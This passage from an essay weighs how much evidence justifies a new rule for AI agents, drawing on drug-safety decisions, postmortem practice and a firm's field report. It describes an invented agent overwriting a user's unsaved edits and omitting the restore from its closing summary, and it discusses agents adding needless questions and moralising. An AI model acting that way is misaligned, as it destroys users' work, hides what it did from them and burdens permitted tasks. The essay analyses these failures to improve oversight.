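The formula compares adding a rule now with never adding it, but a team can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a smaller company runs 1,000 sessions a week, expects to use its current model for another 50 weeks, and has found two failures in the first 1,000 runs. With the figures above, the estimated failure rate is one in 600. At a loss of 10 units per failure, the rule would prevent 0.0133 units of harm per run and cause 0.01, a small net gain.

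There is a 28% chance that the next week will bring no failures. The estimate would then fall to one in 1,000, and the rule would no longer be worth its cost. The company has three options:

| Choice | Expected net gain over 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Add the rule now, with no way to remove it | 167 |
| Wait a week, and add the rule only if another failure occurs | 191 |
| Add the rule now, and remove it if a week passes without another failure | 194 |

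Waiting beats a permanent rule because the company gives up only about 3 units in the first week and avoids a bad rule 28% of the time. A rule that the company can remove without loss is better still. If removal does cause a loss, the removable rule still beats waiting as long as that loss is below about 12 units, slightly more than the loss from one failure. Deleting a line from an instruction file will usually meet that condition, but retraining a model usually won't. An easily reversed rule should therefore require less evidence.

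The calculation assumes that the company can still tell how often the failure would have happened without the rule. An automatic check can record each command it blocks, but an instruction that works leaves no record, so a week without failures could mean that the rule prevented them or that none would have happened anyway. The calculation also assumes that the company can remove the rule in practice. An instruction file can collect needless precautions, as drug labels do, unless somebody sets a date for reviewing each new line.

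Waiting for more evidence doesn't help when no likely result would change the decision. With a loss of 500 and the original starting belief of one in 1,000, the company would need 19,500 runs without a failure before the rule stopped being worthwhile. One more week won't provide that many, so the company may as well add the rule today.

### What a single case can prove

Medicine has several ways of acting on very few reports. For example, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of serious events that medicines often cause, called "designated medical events", and its reviewers always read reports of them. According to EMA's *Signal management*, the list excludes conditions that are common in the general population. RAPS's *EMA Releases List of Medical Events* counts 62 entries, including anaphylactic shock, blindness and liver failure.

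The agency's criteria correspond to terms in the formula. A serious event has a high L. If medicines often cause that kind of event, the starting estimate of p is higher, and if it is otherwise rare, one report is less likely to be a coincidence. The response also takes little work, since reviewers only have to read the report. An agent team could keep a similar list of events, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, and have someone read the full log whenever one occurs.

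Some single cases go further and prove the cause. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four types:

- The drug itself forms the injury. A kidney stone made mostly of the diuretic triamterene could not have existed without it. A stone with only traces of the drug proves nothing, since the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.
- The injury's place or pattern points to the drug, as when a patient who holds aspirin in the mouth gets an ulcer there.
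- A test on the patient reproduces the damage. For a suspected allergy to a drug in sunlight, doctors compare patches of skin with and without the drug, and with and without ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection, and laboratory tests find the same organism in the product.

Aronson and Hauben argue that such cases need no further studies to confirm the cause, but they still want studies to measure the risk. A definitive case proves that p is above zero but doesn't show how large it is.

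Teams that run AI agents can often identify the cause of a failure from a single case. If a log shows the user's edits disappearing at the moment the agent ran a restore command, the team doesn't need a statistical comparison to know that the command destroyed them. The evidence is as strong as an ulcer found directly under an aspirin tablet. But the log doesn't show whether this will happen in one session in 100 or one in a million, and it may not show why the agent chose that command.

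A positive rechallenge, in which a reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, gives some information about frequency as well as cause. If one patient in 1,000 would have the reaction by coincidence in the week after a dose, only one in a million would have it by coincidence after each of two separate doses. That figure holds only if the two occasions are independent, and they aren't for a patient who often has the symptom or expects it to return. As Aronson and Hauben point out, the evidence is therefore stronger if the patient doesn't know when the drug is given, or the doctor compares it with a placebo.

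An agent's failure can be tested by replaying the situation, with a copy that lacks the suspected trigger as the placebo. If the agent fails again in the first replay, the 95% interval for its failure rate in that situation runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even the lower end may be far above the break-even rate for a severe loss, if users get into that situation often enough.

### Fifteen reports and no excess

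In August 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 7, 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. All 15 recovered, but eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel, and another had 18 centimetres of bowel removed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine that month.

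The number of reports alone gave no reason to act, because it was no higher than chance would predict. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* gives a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, or about one per 100,000 a week. Doctors had given some 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 infants should have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. Twelve of the 15 reported cases began in that week.

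CDC had other reasons for concern. The true number was probably well above 12 because of under-reporting, and the timing was suspicious. In CDC's list of the cases, 11 of the 15 began three to five days after a dose and none began on the first two days. People are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, but that tendency should have produced reports from the first two days as well.

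Other sources also showed higher rates in vaccinated infants. At Kaiser, a health-care organisation in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate of the condition in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on a single case, and the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota found a similar rate in recently vaccinated infants, based on a few cases. In trials before the vaccine was licensed, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who had not received the vaccine. None of these comparisons was statistically significant. CDC said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and it acted because the sources were consistent.

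Postponing vaccination until November would also reduce infants' protection only slightly, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. CDC expected more data within several months and could reverse the postponement before most infants needed the vaccine.

The later evidence was much stronger. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose and three to seven times normal after the second, with no increase after the third. CDC estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The 1.5 million doses would have reached at least 500,000 infants, at no more than three doses each, and caused at least 50 extra cases, so most had gone unreported. CDC announced that an advisory committee had withdrawn its recommendation of the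 vaccine on October 22, 1999, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

The same risk could have justified the opposite decision elsewhere. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States, where doctors could prevent most severe complications by replacing lost fluids. Worldwide it killed an estimated 600,000 a year, or roughly one child in 200 at the birth rates of the time. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those deaths would have saved about five children per 10,000, more than twice the number of bowel obstructions it caused. A ban that did little harm in the United States would therefore have done great harm where the disease killed more children. A rule for an AI agent can likewise suit one group of users and harm another, which is a reason to let the second group switch it off.

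### Six blood clots in 6.8 million doses

On April 13, 2021, CDC and FDA (2021) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They had six reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Americans had received 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was about 0.9 per million. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, whose symptoms began six to 13 days after vaccination. One had died, according to AAFP's *ACIP Updates Recommendations on Johnson & Johnson Vaccine*.

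Several facts made six cases persuasive. The combination of clots and low platelets was so unusual that very few cases were expected. Nobody had reported a case after either of the other two COVID-19 vaccines in US use, which rely on a different technology. European doctors had seen the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which has a similar design to Johnson & Johnson's. Doctors also needed to know at once, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

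*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses by April 21, including three deaths. Part of the increase came from a wider case definition, which now included clots outside the brain. Twelve of the 15 patients had the original type. The reported rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women, with no cases in men since the vaccine's authorisation.

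The committee compared these risks with the harm from COVID-19 that a million doses would prevent:

| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| Intensive-care admissions prevented | 56 | 661 |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |

The balance favoured the vaccine in both groups but was much closer for younger women. If patients died at the same rate as the first 15, seven clotting cases would mean one or two deaths, while the vaccine would prevent six. For the whole adult population, a model estimated that six more months of vaccination at half the earlier pace would lead to 26 clotting cases and prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths. Limiting the vaccine to people over 50 would avoid 24 of the clotting cases but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths.

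On April 23, after a ten-day pause, the committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning about clots in women under 50. The four dissenters wanted stronger wording about that group. Ten days of vaccination at the full earlier pace is about a ninth of the six-month total in the model, so the pause would have prevented about three clotting cases and led to roughly 65 to 160 deaths if nobody had made up for the missed doses. The actual number of deaths was lower because people could get another vaccine or a later appointment. The pause also helped doctors learn to recognise the syndrome and avoid heparin, though a prominent warning without a pause might have taught them the same thing.

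The FDA later concluded that the evidence supported a causal relationship. By March 18, 2022, it had counted 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths. That was 3.23 cases per million doses, nearly four times the rate at the time of the pause. The CDC had already recommended the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's in December 2021, and in May 2022 the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's to some people, as NHPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022) reported.

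A fourfold rise in risk would not have reversed the April 2021 balance of benefit and harm for older women. But the cost of a restriction had probably fallen, because by then most people who wanted a different vaccine could easily get one. A team should therefore recalculate both sides of the formula when it reviews a rule.

The regulators took a temporary step after six reports, added a warning after 15 and imposed a lasting restriction after 60. An agent team can similarly switch off a risky command for a few days while it investigates. This pause requires much less evidence than a permanent ban, as long as it has an end date.

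### Why vivid incidents make bad rules

Both vaccine decisions began with alarming cases, but the officials could compare them with dose counts and background rates. People who write a rule straight after a bad incident often have only the incident. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that this produces bad rules even when the people are careful. A rule governs a whole class of future cases, and he argues that the case in front of a judge distorts the judge's picture of the others. He is disputing lawyers' traditional belief that judges make better law when deciding a real dispute than in the abstract, because the dispute shows them how a rule will work.

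He draws on research into several mental habits. The availability heuristic leads people to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so they overestimate the chance of a hurricane if there was one last week. Anchoring pulls later estimates towards the first case a person considers, even after a warning. A striking feature of that case can also determine what people look for in other cases. A judge must also resolve the dispute, and so naturally favours a rule that gives the right result for the people in court.

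One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire*, the US Supreme Court's 1999 decision on which expert witnesses a court should hear. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on its manufacturer, although the owner had driven on it until it was bald and it had several poor repairs. The court had no data on how many future experts would be bogus, but it wrote a rule well suited to bogus experts. Schauer acknowledges that his own examples may be unrepresentative and show only that the problem exists.

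He also doubts that later cases will correct a bad rule. Parties rarely go to court over a question that an existing rule clearly answers, so judges seldom see the cases in which a clear rule gives a bad result. Similarly, a user who answers an agent's needless question and gets on with the work files no complaint, so the team never learns that the rule made extra work. A team can also make the opposite mistake. A rule that is right 99% of the time can look bad to someone who sees only the other 1%, and constant small changes can make it worse, much like moving Deming's funnel after every drop.

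A vivid incident can distort all four terms of the formula. It makes p seem higher because the failure is easy to recall, and L seem higher if the team treats an extreme loss as typical. The rule can seem more effective than it is because the team designed it to prevent this incident and not the others in its class. And c seems low because nobody talks about the people the rule will interrupt.

The error in L alone can change the decision. Suppose that one failure in 200 causes a loss of 500 units and the rest cause a loss of 5. The average loss is about 7.5, and with the earlier figures the team needs three failures in 1,000 runs to justify a rule. If the team has just heard from the user who lost 500 and treats that as the typical loss, it will think the rule is justified even with no failures in those runs.

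Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, find the same problem in ordinary regulation, which increasingly follows notorious and unrepresentative events. Schauer suggests delaying a rule until several cases show what the class looks like, or deciding the first case narrowly. He warns that delay doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first case may still shape how people see the later ones.

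Other legal scholars defend learning from cases. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, accepts many of Schauer's points but thinks neither making rules from cases nor writing them in the abstract is always better. People who write rules in the abstract make their own mistakes. The US Congress wrote the RICO statute to fight the mafia, and lawyers have since used it against many targets Congress never considered. Concrete examples can also help people reason. In one logic puzzle, fewer than 25% of people find the answer when the puzzle uses letters and numbers on cards, but about 75% do when it involves checking who in a bar is old enough to drink. Sherwin adds that judges broaden their view when they compare a new dispute with earlier ones.

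The invented company's case supports both sides. Only the details of the incident reveal that a restore command would get around the rule "Never delete files without asking." But the team needs its logs to learn that the agent deletes files in a third of its sessions and is nearly always right to do so. The incident is therefore the better guide to e, but a random sample of sessions gives better estimates of p and c.

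### The people harmed while a team waits

The obvious objection to Schauer's advice is that more people are harmed while a team waits for more cases. If the invented company studies its failure for a month before it acts, about 600 users will each lose two hours' work. If CDC had let rotavirus vaccination continue at its earlier pace until the October decision, doctors would have given about 540,000 more doses. At one or two extra bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants, those doses would have caused about 20 to 100 more cases, depending on how many went to infants who had not yet had a dose.

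The Johnson & Johnson pause shows that acting early can also harm people. This harm is harder to notice because nobody can identify the person who caught COVID-19 for lack of a particular appointment, whereas each clotting case is a known patient with a medical file. The formula counts harm from a missing rule and harm from an unnecessary one equally. Waiting for n runs causes a net harm of n × (p × e × L − c). If the part in brackets is negative, waiting saves users from a bad rule.

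Schauer's advice therefore fits broad rules against modest harms. If a failure causes a loss of 5 units, a company that adds the rule after a single upsetting case in 1,000 runs will lose on average, because the rule saves an estimated 0.004 units per run and costs 0.01. Waiting for the fourth failure is right even though four people suffer the loss first. If the loss is 500 units, the estimated saving after a single case is 0.4 units per run. Waiting another 1,000 runs would then cost about 390 units on average, and more evidence would be very unlikely to change the decision.

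A severe incident can also justify a much narrower rule than the one people first propose. After an agent wipes a user's home folder, a team might want the agent to ask before every deletion. The team could instead block only commands that delete an entire home folder, which almost nobody needs an agent to do. If the block inconveniences one user in 100,000, and each inconvenience counts as one unit of harm, then c is 0.00001, and with a loss of 500 the block breaks even at a failure rate of one in 40 million. One verified case is plenty of evidence for that block, and the team could reasonably have added it before any case occurred. Anthropic's published criteria for firm rules also include how severe an error would be. For the broader rule, the team still has to count how often users wanted the agent's other deletions, because one lost home folder doesn't show that.

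## From incident to remedy: what software postmortems add

Even a single lost home folder can show a team several points where something could have prevented the loss. Software companies look for those points in a postmortem, a written review of what happened, why, and what the company will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes the process. AI companies now publish similar reviews, such as Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem and OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins.

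### What earns an investigation

Google's teams have some freedom to choose their own triggers for a postmortem. The common ones are:

- downtime or degraded service that users notice, beyond a set threshold
- data loss of any kind
- an intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release
- a resolution time above a set threshold
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem

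Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a postmortem. Google advises teams to set these criteria before an incident, so that everyone knows when a review is due. That also makes it harder for people to decide whether to hold a review based on how upsetting the incident was.

Any loss of data, however small, is enough to justify a postmortem, whereas a slowdown has to pass a threshold. This makes sense because a deleted file may be lost for good, while a slow service recovers. Drug regulators similarly read every report of liver failure but not every report of a headache.

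One incident therefore justifies an investigation, which requires much less evidence than a rule, just as a safety signal about a drug justifies a closer look before anyone changes the label.

Taken literally, the data-loss trigger would require the invented company to write 20 postmortems a day, and each takes a lot of work. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues found that the documents for an incident at Microsoft averaged 4,542 words and that about nine engineers took part in the discussion. Microsoft requires a review only for severe incidents. The invented team could review one loss in full, file similar ones as variants of it, and start a new review only when a loss didn't fit the existing explanation.

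For failures that happen all the time, Google also uses a rate-based trigger, which its guide *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* calls an error budget. A service meant to work 99.99% of the time has an error budget of 0.01%. If the service uses up its budget for the month, the team stops releasing changes, except urgent fixes, until the service regains some of the budget or a new month starts. If the invented company allowed one loss in 10,000 sessions, its budget would be 60 losses a month, and at 20 a day it would run out in three days. The team would then have to deal with the losses but could choose the remedy.

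### From timeline to action items

Suppose the invented team reviews the case of the user who lost two hours of edits. It starts with a timeline that runs from the request for passing tests to the user's discovery of the loss the next morning. Most of the timeline can come from the session log, which shows that the agent listed the uncommitted files a minute before it overwrote them, so it had the information it needed.

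The team then looks for everything that contributed to the failure. Dogga and colleagues describe a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform that failed after one customer sent it 60 times the load it could handle. The engineer who wrote the review attributed the incident to a load threshold, but they found several other factors. Neither the customer's system nor the service limited the traffic. Failed requests didn't release the resources they had taken, no automatic check detected the early symptoms, and the engineers couldn't see their measurements because these were stored with the service that had failed. Either a traffic limit or a fix for the unreleased resources would have been enough to prevent the outage.

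The invented team might list these factors:

- The user had no other copy of the edits.
- The request mentioned passing tests but not the unfinished work.
- The agent treated unfinished edits as a fault to remove.
- The restore command overwrote them without saving a copy.
- The agent's closing message left out the restore, so the user didn't look for the edits until the next day.

If the restore command had saved a copy, the user would have kept the edits despite the agent's poor judgment. A team that ended its analysis at "the agent misjudged the edits" would probably have written an instruction about judgment and overlooked the command.

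Each remedy becomes an action item. The later *Postmortem Culture* chapter, in Google's workbook, recommends giving every item one owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. It criticises an imaginary postmortem for items that begin with "improve" and for a plan to "make humans less error-prone", because changing automated systems is generally more reliable than changing people's behaviour. An item such as "Tell the agent to be more careful" has much the same weakness, and nobody could tell when it was finished.

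Google files action items in the same system as ordinary software bugs and monitors whether teams complete them. The workbook gives an example of what this follow-up can achieve. Google was retiring one rack of servers when part of the process failed, so engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug caused the software to treat an empty list as "no filter". It erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide within minutes. Users noticed only a slight slowdown because Google's main data centres took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

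Engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the software after that single incident. Three years later, a similar failure took some of the machines out of service. Google says the earlier action items made this failure far smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is the company's own judgment, with no comparison case, but it is plausible because the checks addressed mass shutdowns in general, not only the empty list.

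### How much evidence each remedy needs

Under the break-even formula, one incident can justify some remedies but not others, because the cost c is close to zero for a remedy that users never encounter and can be large for one that affects every session.

| Remedy | In the invented case | Who bears the cost | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Replay the user's project before each release | The team, in computing time | One verified failure |
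| Monitor | Raise an alert when the agent discards uncommitted work | The team, in alerts to read | One verified failure, if staff can handle the alerts |
| Better tool | Have the restore command save a copy first | Engineers once, then users for a few seconds per use | One failure that exposes the defect, and a rough count of uses |
| Permission change | Hold the restore command until the user approves | Everyone whose agent uses the command properly | Counts of both losses and proper uses |
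| Written rule | Tell the agent to save a copy first | Every session that loads the line | Replays in which the failure recurs without the line and becomes rarer with it |

Programmers routinely write a regression test after a single bug. The test recreates the conditions that caused the bug and runs before every release, so that the bug doesn't return unnoticed. If the bug would never have returned anyway, the test wastes a little computing time.

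With an agent, one run of the test isn't enough. If the agent destroys the edits in 30% of replays, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one loss. If it does so in 3% of replays, the team needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even 100 runs per release are a small burden compared with asking thousands of users a question every day. But the test prevents losses only if the team acts on the result, and it covers only situations like the one in which the agent failed.

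Like a test, a monitor adds little burden at first because it doesn't change what the agent does. The work it creates depends on how often it raises an alert. In the invented team's week of logs, only 110 of the 2,000 sessions with a command that could discard uncommitted work ended in a loss, so an alert on every such command would be a false alarm 94% of the time. The team could wait until it can narrow the alert, or send the monitor only a sample of sessions.

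The remaining remedies constrain every later run in their scope, so they are standing rules and need more evidence. Holding those 2,000 commands for approval would take users about 17 hours a week at half a minute each, compared with less than three hours for saving a copy. It could also leave an overnight session waiting. Requiring approval is still worthwhile if users read the question and answer it correctly, because the losses waste far more time. The team can tell this only because it counted proper uses as well as losses.

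A written rule is the quickest remedy to add, but it needs the most evidence because the agent may not follow it and it may affect unrelated tasks.

### What many postmortems show together

A company that keeps its postmortems can search them for causes that recur across incidents that look different. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems written between 2010 and 2017, and it separates what triggered each outage from the underlying cause. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, and hardware 2%. The most common underlying cause was software (41%), followed by failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%).

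The figures are shares of outages, so they don't give the risk of any one release. They still suggest that when an agent starts to fail more often, its makers should check their own recent changes before they write an instruction for it.

*How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022) examined incidents in Microsoft Teams, a meeting and messaging service. According to Satarin's (2023) talk on the study, bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the 152 serious incidents, but engineers ended only 21% of the 152 by correcting code or configuration. Most often, they restored service by rolling back a recent change (22%). A team running an AI agent can likewise withdraw a faulty update today and work out the lasting remedy later.

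The Teams study excluded about 35% of incidents because they had no complete postmortem. The lesson was unclear in 37.5% of the rest. So a thorough review of a serious failure often ends without an obvious remedy, and a team that insists on one new rule per incident will write some rules without a good reason.

In the largest of these studies, Dogga and colleagues spent more than four person-years studying 2,051 serious incidents in 468 Azure services. They found an average of 3.6 contributing factors per incident, and about a quarter of incidents had only one. The most common factors were a missing alert (34% of incidents), a bug in a recent code change (25%), too little recorded data about the service (18%) and missing tests (17%).

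Microsoft turned some of these patterns into standing rules. In one large part of Azure, code without adequate tests had contributed to many incidents, so managers required a minimum level of test coverage for all new code. Missing traffic limits were also common, and a new group set out to build a shared traffic-limiting service. Both remedies came from pooled reviews rather than one dramatic outage. The reviews showed that each gap had contributed to many incidents, including ones whose immediate causes had little in common.

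Pooling also has weaknesses. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 reviews and found that engineers had assigned the wrong cause label in 29%, so a count based on the original labels would have misled the company. All the incidents were serious. Because a working alert can stop a fault from becoming serious, missing alerts will look common in any such collection, and the study doesn't compare them with how many alerts were missing in services that had no incidents. After nearly two years of labelling, the researchers still needed a new cause category about once in every 20 incidents, and rules based on past incidents would not have covered those.

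The Verica Open Incident Database collects incident reports that companies have made public. In its first year it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, and ITOps Times reported that only a quarter identified a root cause. A year later its creator, Verica, had examined nearly 10,000 incidents and found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. If that holds inside a single company too, a trigger based on resolution time will select many harmless incidents and miss some harmful short ones, such as an agent erasing a folder in a second.

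Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 reports in the VOID for terms related to automation and analysed 189 of them in detail. People had to step in to resolve 75% of those incidents, and automation had made some of them worse. The 75% probably overstates how often automation needs human help, because companies rarely publish a report when it fixes a fault on its own. Even so, these findings are a reason to test a new automatic check on an agent as carefully as any other software.

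### Objections to fixing what went wrong

Many engineers object to the search for a single root cause. The Azure data support them, since most incidents had several factors and the label often named only one. Nash (2022) adds in *Tales from the VOID* that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes or speak up about problems. Google instead looks for all the contributing causes and writes postmortems that blame nobody. When an agent fails, the engineer who wrote its prompt has a career to protect and may prefer an explanation that blames the model.

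Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, raises a more basic objection in *How Complex Systems Fail*. Cook argues that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, because the hidden faults that combined to cause it keep changing. Measures against the last step before an accident therefore prevent little. They also make the system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail and makes the next accident harder to predict. Cook's diagram of this cycle goes from reviews that blame "human error" to new rules, training and technology, then to a more brittle system and another failure.

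Cook's first claim doesn't fit the invented agent, which repeats much the same accident 20 times a day because every copy of the model shares the same tendencies. The claim fits better when a loss needed an unusual combination of circumstances and doesn't recur in a hundred replays. Google's erased disks fall in between, because a similar but not identical failure happened later, and the earlier fixes apparently helped.

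The point about complexity applies to agents more widely, because each new instruction can interact with all the existing ones. This is a reason to prefer remedies that remove a hazard, such as a restore command that can't destroy anything, over ones that add a condition for the agent to remember.

Other safety researchers think such pessimism goes too far. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises a related theory, developed by Charles Perrow after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that accidents are inevitable in some technological systems. The paper accepts that the difficulties are real but considers the theory too gloomy about dealing with them. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, attacks the "New View" of safety, which shares much of Cook's distrust of conventional remedies, arguing that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that its methods improve workplace safety. This criticism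 doesn't show that conventional remedies work, but it does mean that critics of new rules should have to show results too.

Even remedies that make sense one at a time can pile up. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, take that term from a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues, who used it for procedures and documents that people produce in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Rae and colleagues described three ways in which it arises, and each has a counterpart in an agent's instructions:

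- Duplication: the system prompt, the instruction file and the tool's description all contain the same warning.
- Generalisation: after one lost edit, the agent must ask before deleting anything, including temporary files.
- Over-specification: a simple instruction to keep a copy grows into a page about individual git commands.

Safety clutter grows much as drug labels do. An accident creates pressure to add requirements, but nothing creates similar pressure to remove them. Researchers quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* found that none of the organisations they studied required evidence before adding a safety activity.

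Raheemy and colleagues studied safety clutter in construction through focus groups with 29 safety professionals and about 200 hours of observation at 11 building sites, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026). One participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms. A supervisor described a crew that heard the same advice about heat in three meetings in one day. Serious accidents often led to blanket requirements that also covered work without the same risk. A superintendent told the researchers, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not."

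These are workers' judgments about their own paperwork, and Raheemy and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries. They also warn that clearing it out too broadly may remove useful safeguards. In their view, whether an activity is clutter depends on how people carry it out, so the same briefing can be valuable on one site and useless on another. Similarly, an instruction to ask first is useful when an agent is about to overwrite unsaved work but not when it is about to clear old build output, so narrowing the instruction is safer than deleting it.

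### Was a rule missing, or did the agent not follow it?

Before a team writes a new rule, it should check whether the agent already had one that covered the failure. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) is a field report from Takase, a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialised AI agents on Claude models. For months the owners wrote a rule after every mistake. They then had AI workers search about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 for failures that someone or something had caught. One search covered conversations with signs of a correction, and the other covered the rest.

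| Where the failure arose | Conversations with signs of a correction (795 failures) | All other conversations (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant rule was loaded | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| The rule was loaded without the context that explained when to use it | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| The agent didn't recognise that the rule applied | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| The agent recognised the rule and did something else | 12.1% | 12.7% |

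In about 91% of cases, the model already had the rule and its context when it failed. The report concludes that teams should not respond to failures by writing another rule by default.

The finer divisions are unreliable. A stronger model regraded a sample, moved about 9% of the "not recognised" cases to the last row, and found another 13% ambiguous. The quoted evidence fully supported the AI workers' label in only 44% of cases. The broad result is better supported, since a second search with a stricter method also found that about 96% of failures were due to something other than missing knowledge. Still, this is one firm's account of its own system, which the owners were repairing while they measured it, and they chose to publish the account. Firms with shorter rulebooks may have far more missing rules.

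The larger problem is that the search could find only failures, and a rule that works prevents them. The report also counted 19 occasions when the agents had redone work that the business had already settled. The human caught 14, automatic checks caught five and written rules caught none. In a correction added after publication, the business said it had found the 19 by looking for the human's complaints, a method that could not have detected cases where a written rule worked.

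An experiment in the same report suggests that rules help. The business replayed real failures 192 times across three models, with and without the relevant rule. On the strongest model, the failure rate was 9% without the rule and 3% with it. If the six groups were equal in size, each had 32 replays, so the strongest model failed about three times without the rule and once with it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

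Suppose the effect is real, though, and the rulebook covers 99% of the situations where the agents might fail. For every 10,000 such situations, the 100 without a rule would produce nine failures and the 9,900 with one would produce 297. Only 2.9% of the failures would then involve a missing rule, about the same share as the business found, even though the rules prevented two-thirds of failures where they applied. The field report's main finding is therefore compatible with a rulebook that works well. It supports the narrower conclusion that a business with so many rules has little to gain from adding another.

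Checking a single incident takes a few minutes. The team looks at what the agent had loaded when it failed. If no rule covered the case, the team can replay the failure with a draft rule and see whether it helps. If a rule did cover it, a second copy would probably be clutter, and the team should find out why the first one didn't work. The rule may be vague, or other text may contradict it. The owners of the calligraphy business once corrected a fact in three places, but the agent relied on an outdated notice they had overlooked.

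Failing that, the team can build the constraint into a tool instead of stating it in text. The business's written warnings that its web tool invented the contents of PDF files failed three times, and blocking PDF addresses ended the problem. Such checks can also interrupt agents needlessly. Another of the business's checks stops an agent from saving new research until it has named any earlier work on the subject, but only about one in eight of these interruptions catches a real duplicate.

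## How AI labs revise their written rules of behaviour

OpenAI has more reason to be careful about revising its Model Spec than a small business, which can rewrite a rule whenever one of its agents fails. Hundreds of millions of people want different things from the same OpenAI model, and OpenAI trains and tests its models against the Spec.

### How a clause gets into the Model Spec

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI gives four recurring reasons for changing it:

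- Users and other outsiders point out a confusing passage, an unusual case or a failure.
- Staff see patterns during development and testing, including wording that reasonable people interpret differently.
- OpenAI changes one of its broader policies on behaviour or safety.
- Models gain new abilities, or OpenAI releases a new kind of product. This led to rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18.

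The last two can produce a rule before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI describes what staff notice as "patterns", which implies more than one case, but it doesn't specify how many.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the text, and engineers, lawyers, safety researchers and communications staff all comment before a broad group approves it. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often they agree, especially once they have written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This process gives some protection against the bad rules that Schauer thinks vivid cases produce, because someone who has just read an upsetting complaint has to persuade colleagues who haven't. But it doesn't provide the missing counts of how often a failure happens, and if the reviewers have all heard only about the same dramatic incident, they may all misjudge how common such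 failures are.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI usually aims to describe how it wants models to behave zero to three months from now. A model that breaks a new clause may therefore not yet have been trained to follow it, in which case a second clause wouldn't help. OpenAI gives three other reasons why models depart from the Spec. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for reasons that lead it wrong in other cases. When training has taught something that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and either changes the model or rewrites the rule to fit the model's behaviour.

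Many clauses come with worked examples, usually a short request with one answer that follows the Spec and one that breaks it. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first raises ethical questions for the user to consider. OpenAI includes only a few examples and chooses hard requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. OpenAI could add a real failure to the Spec as an example under an existing principle, which would clarify that principle without adding a new one.

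For decisions that depend on many details, OpenAI lists considerations instead of giving a fixed instruction. To limit side effects, it wants a model to minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible steps, while still finishing the task efficiently. This guidance would serve the invented team better than "never delete files without asking" because it covers the restore command, and an agent could follow it by saving a copy first, without asking the user.

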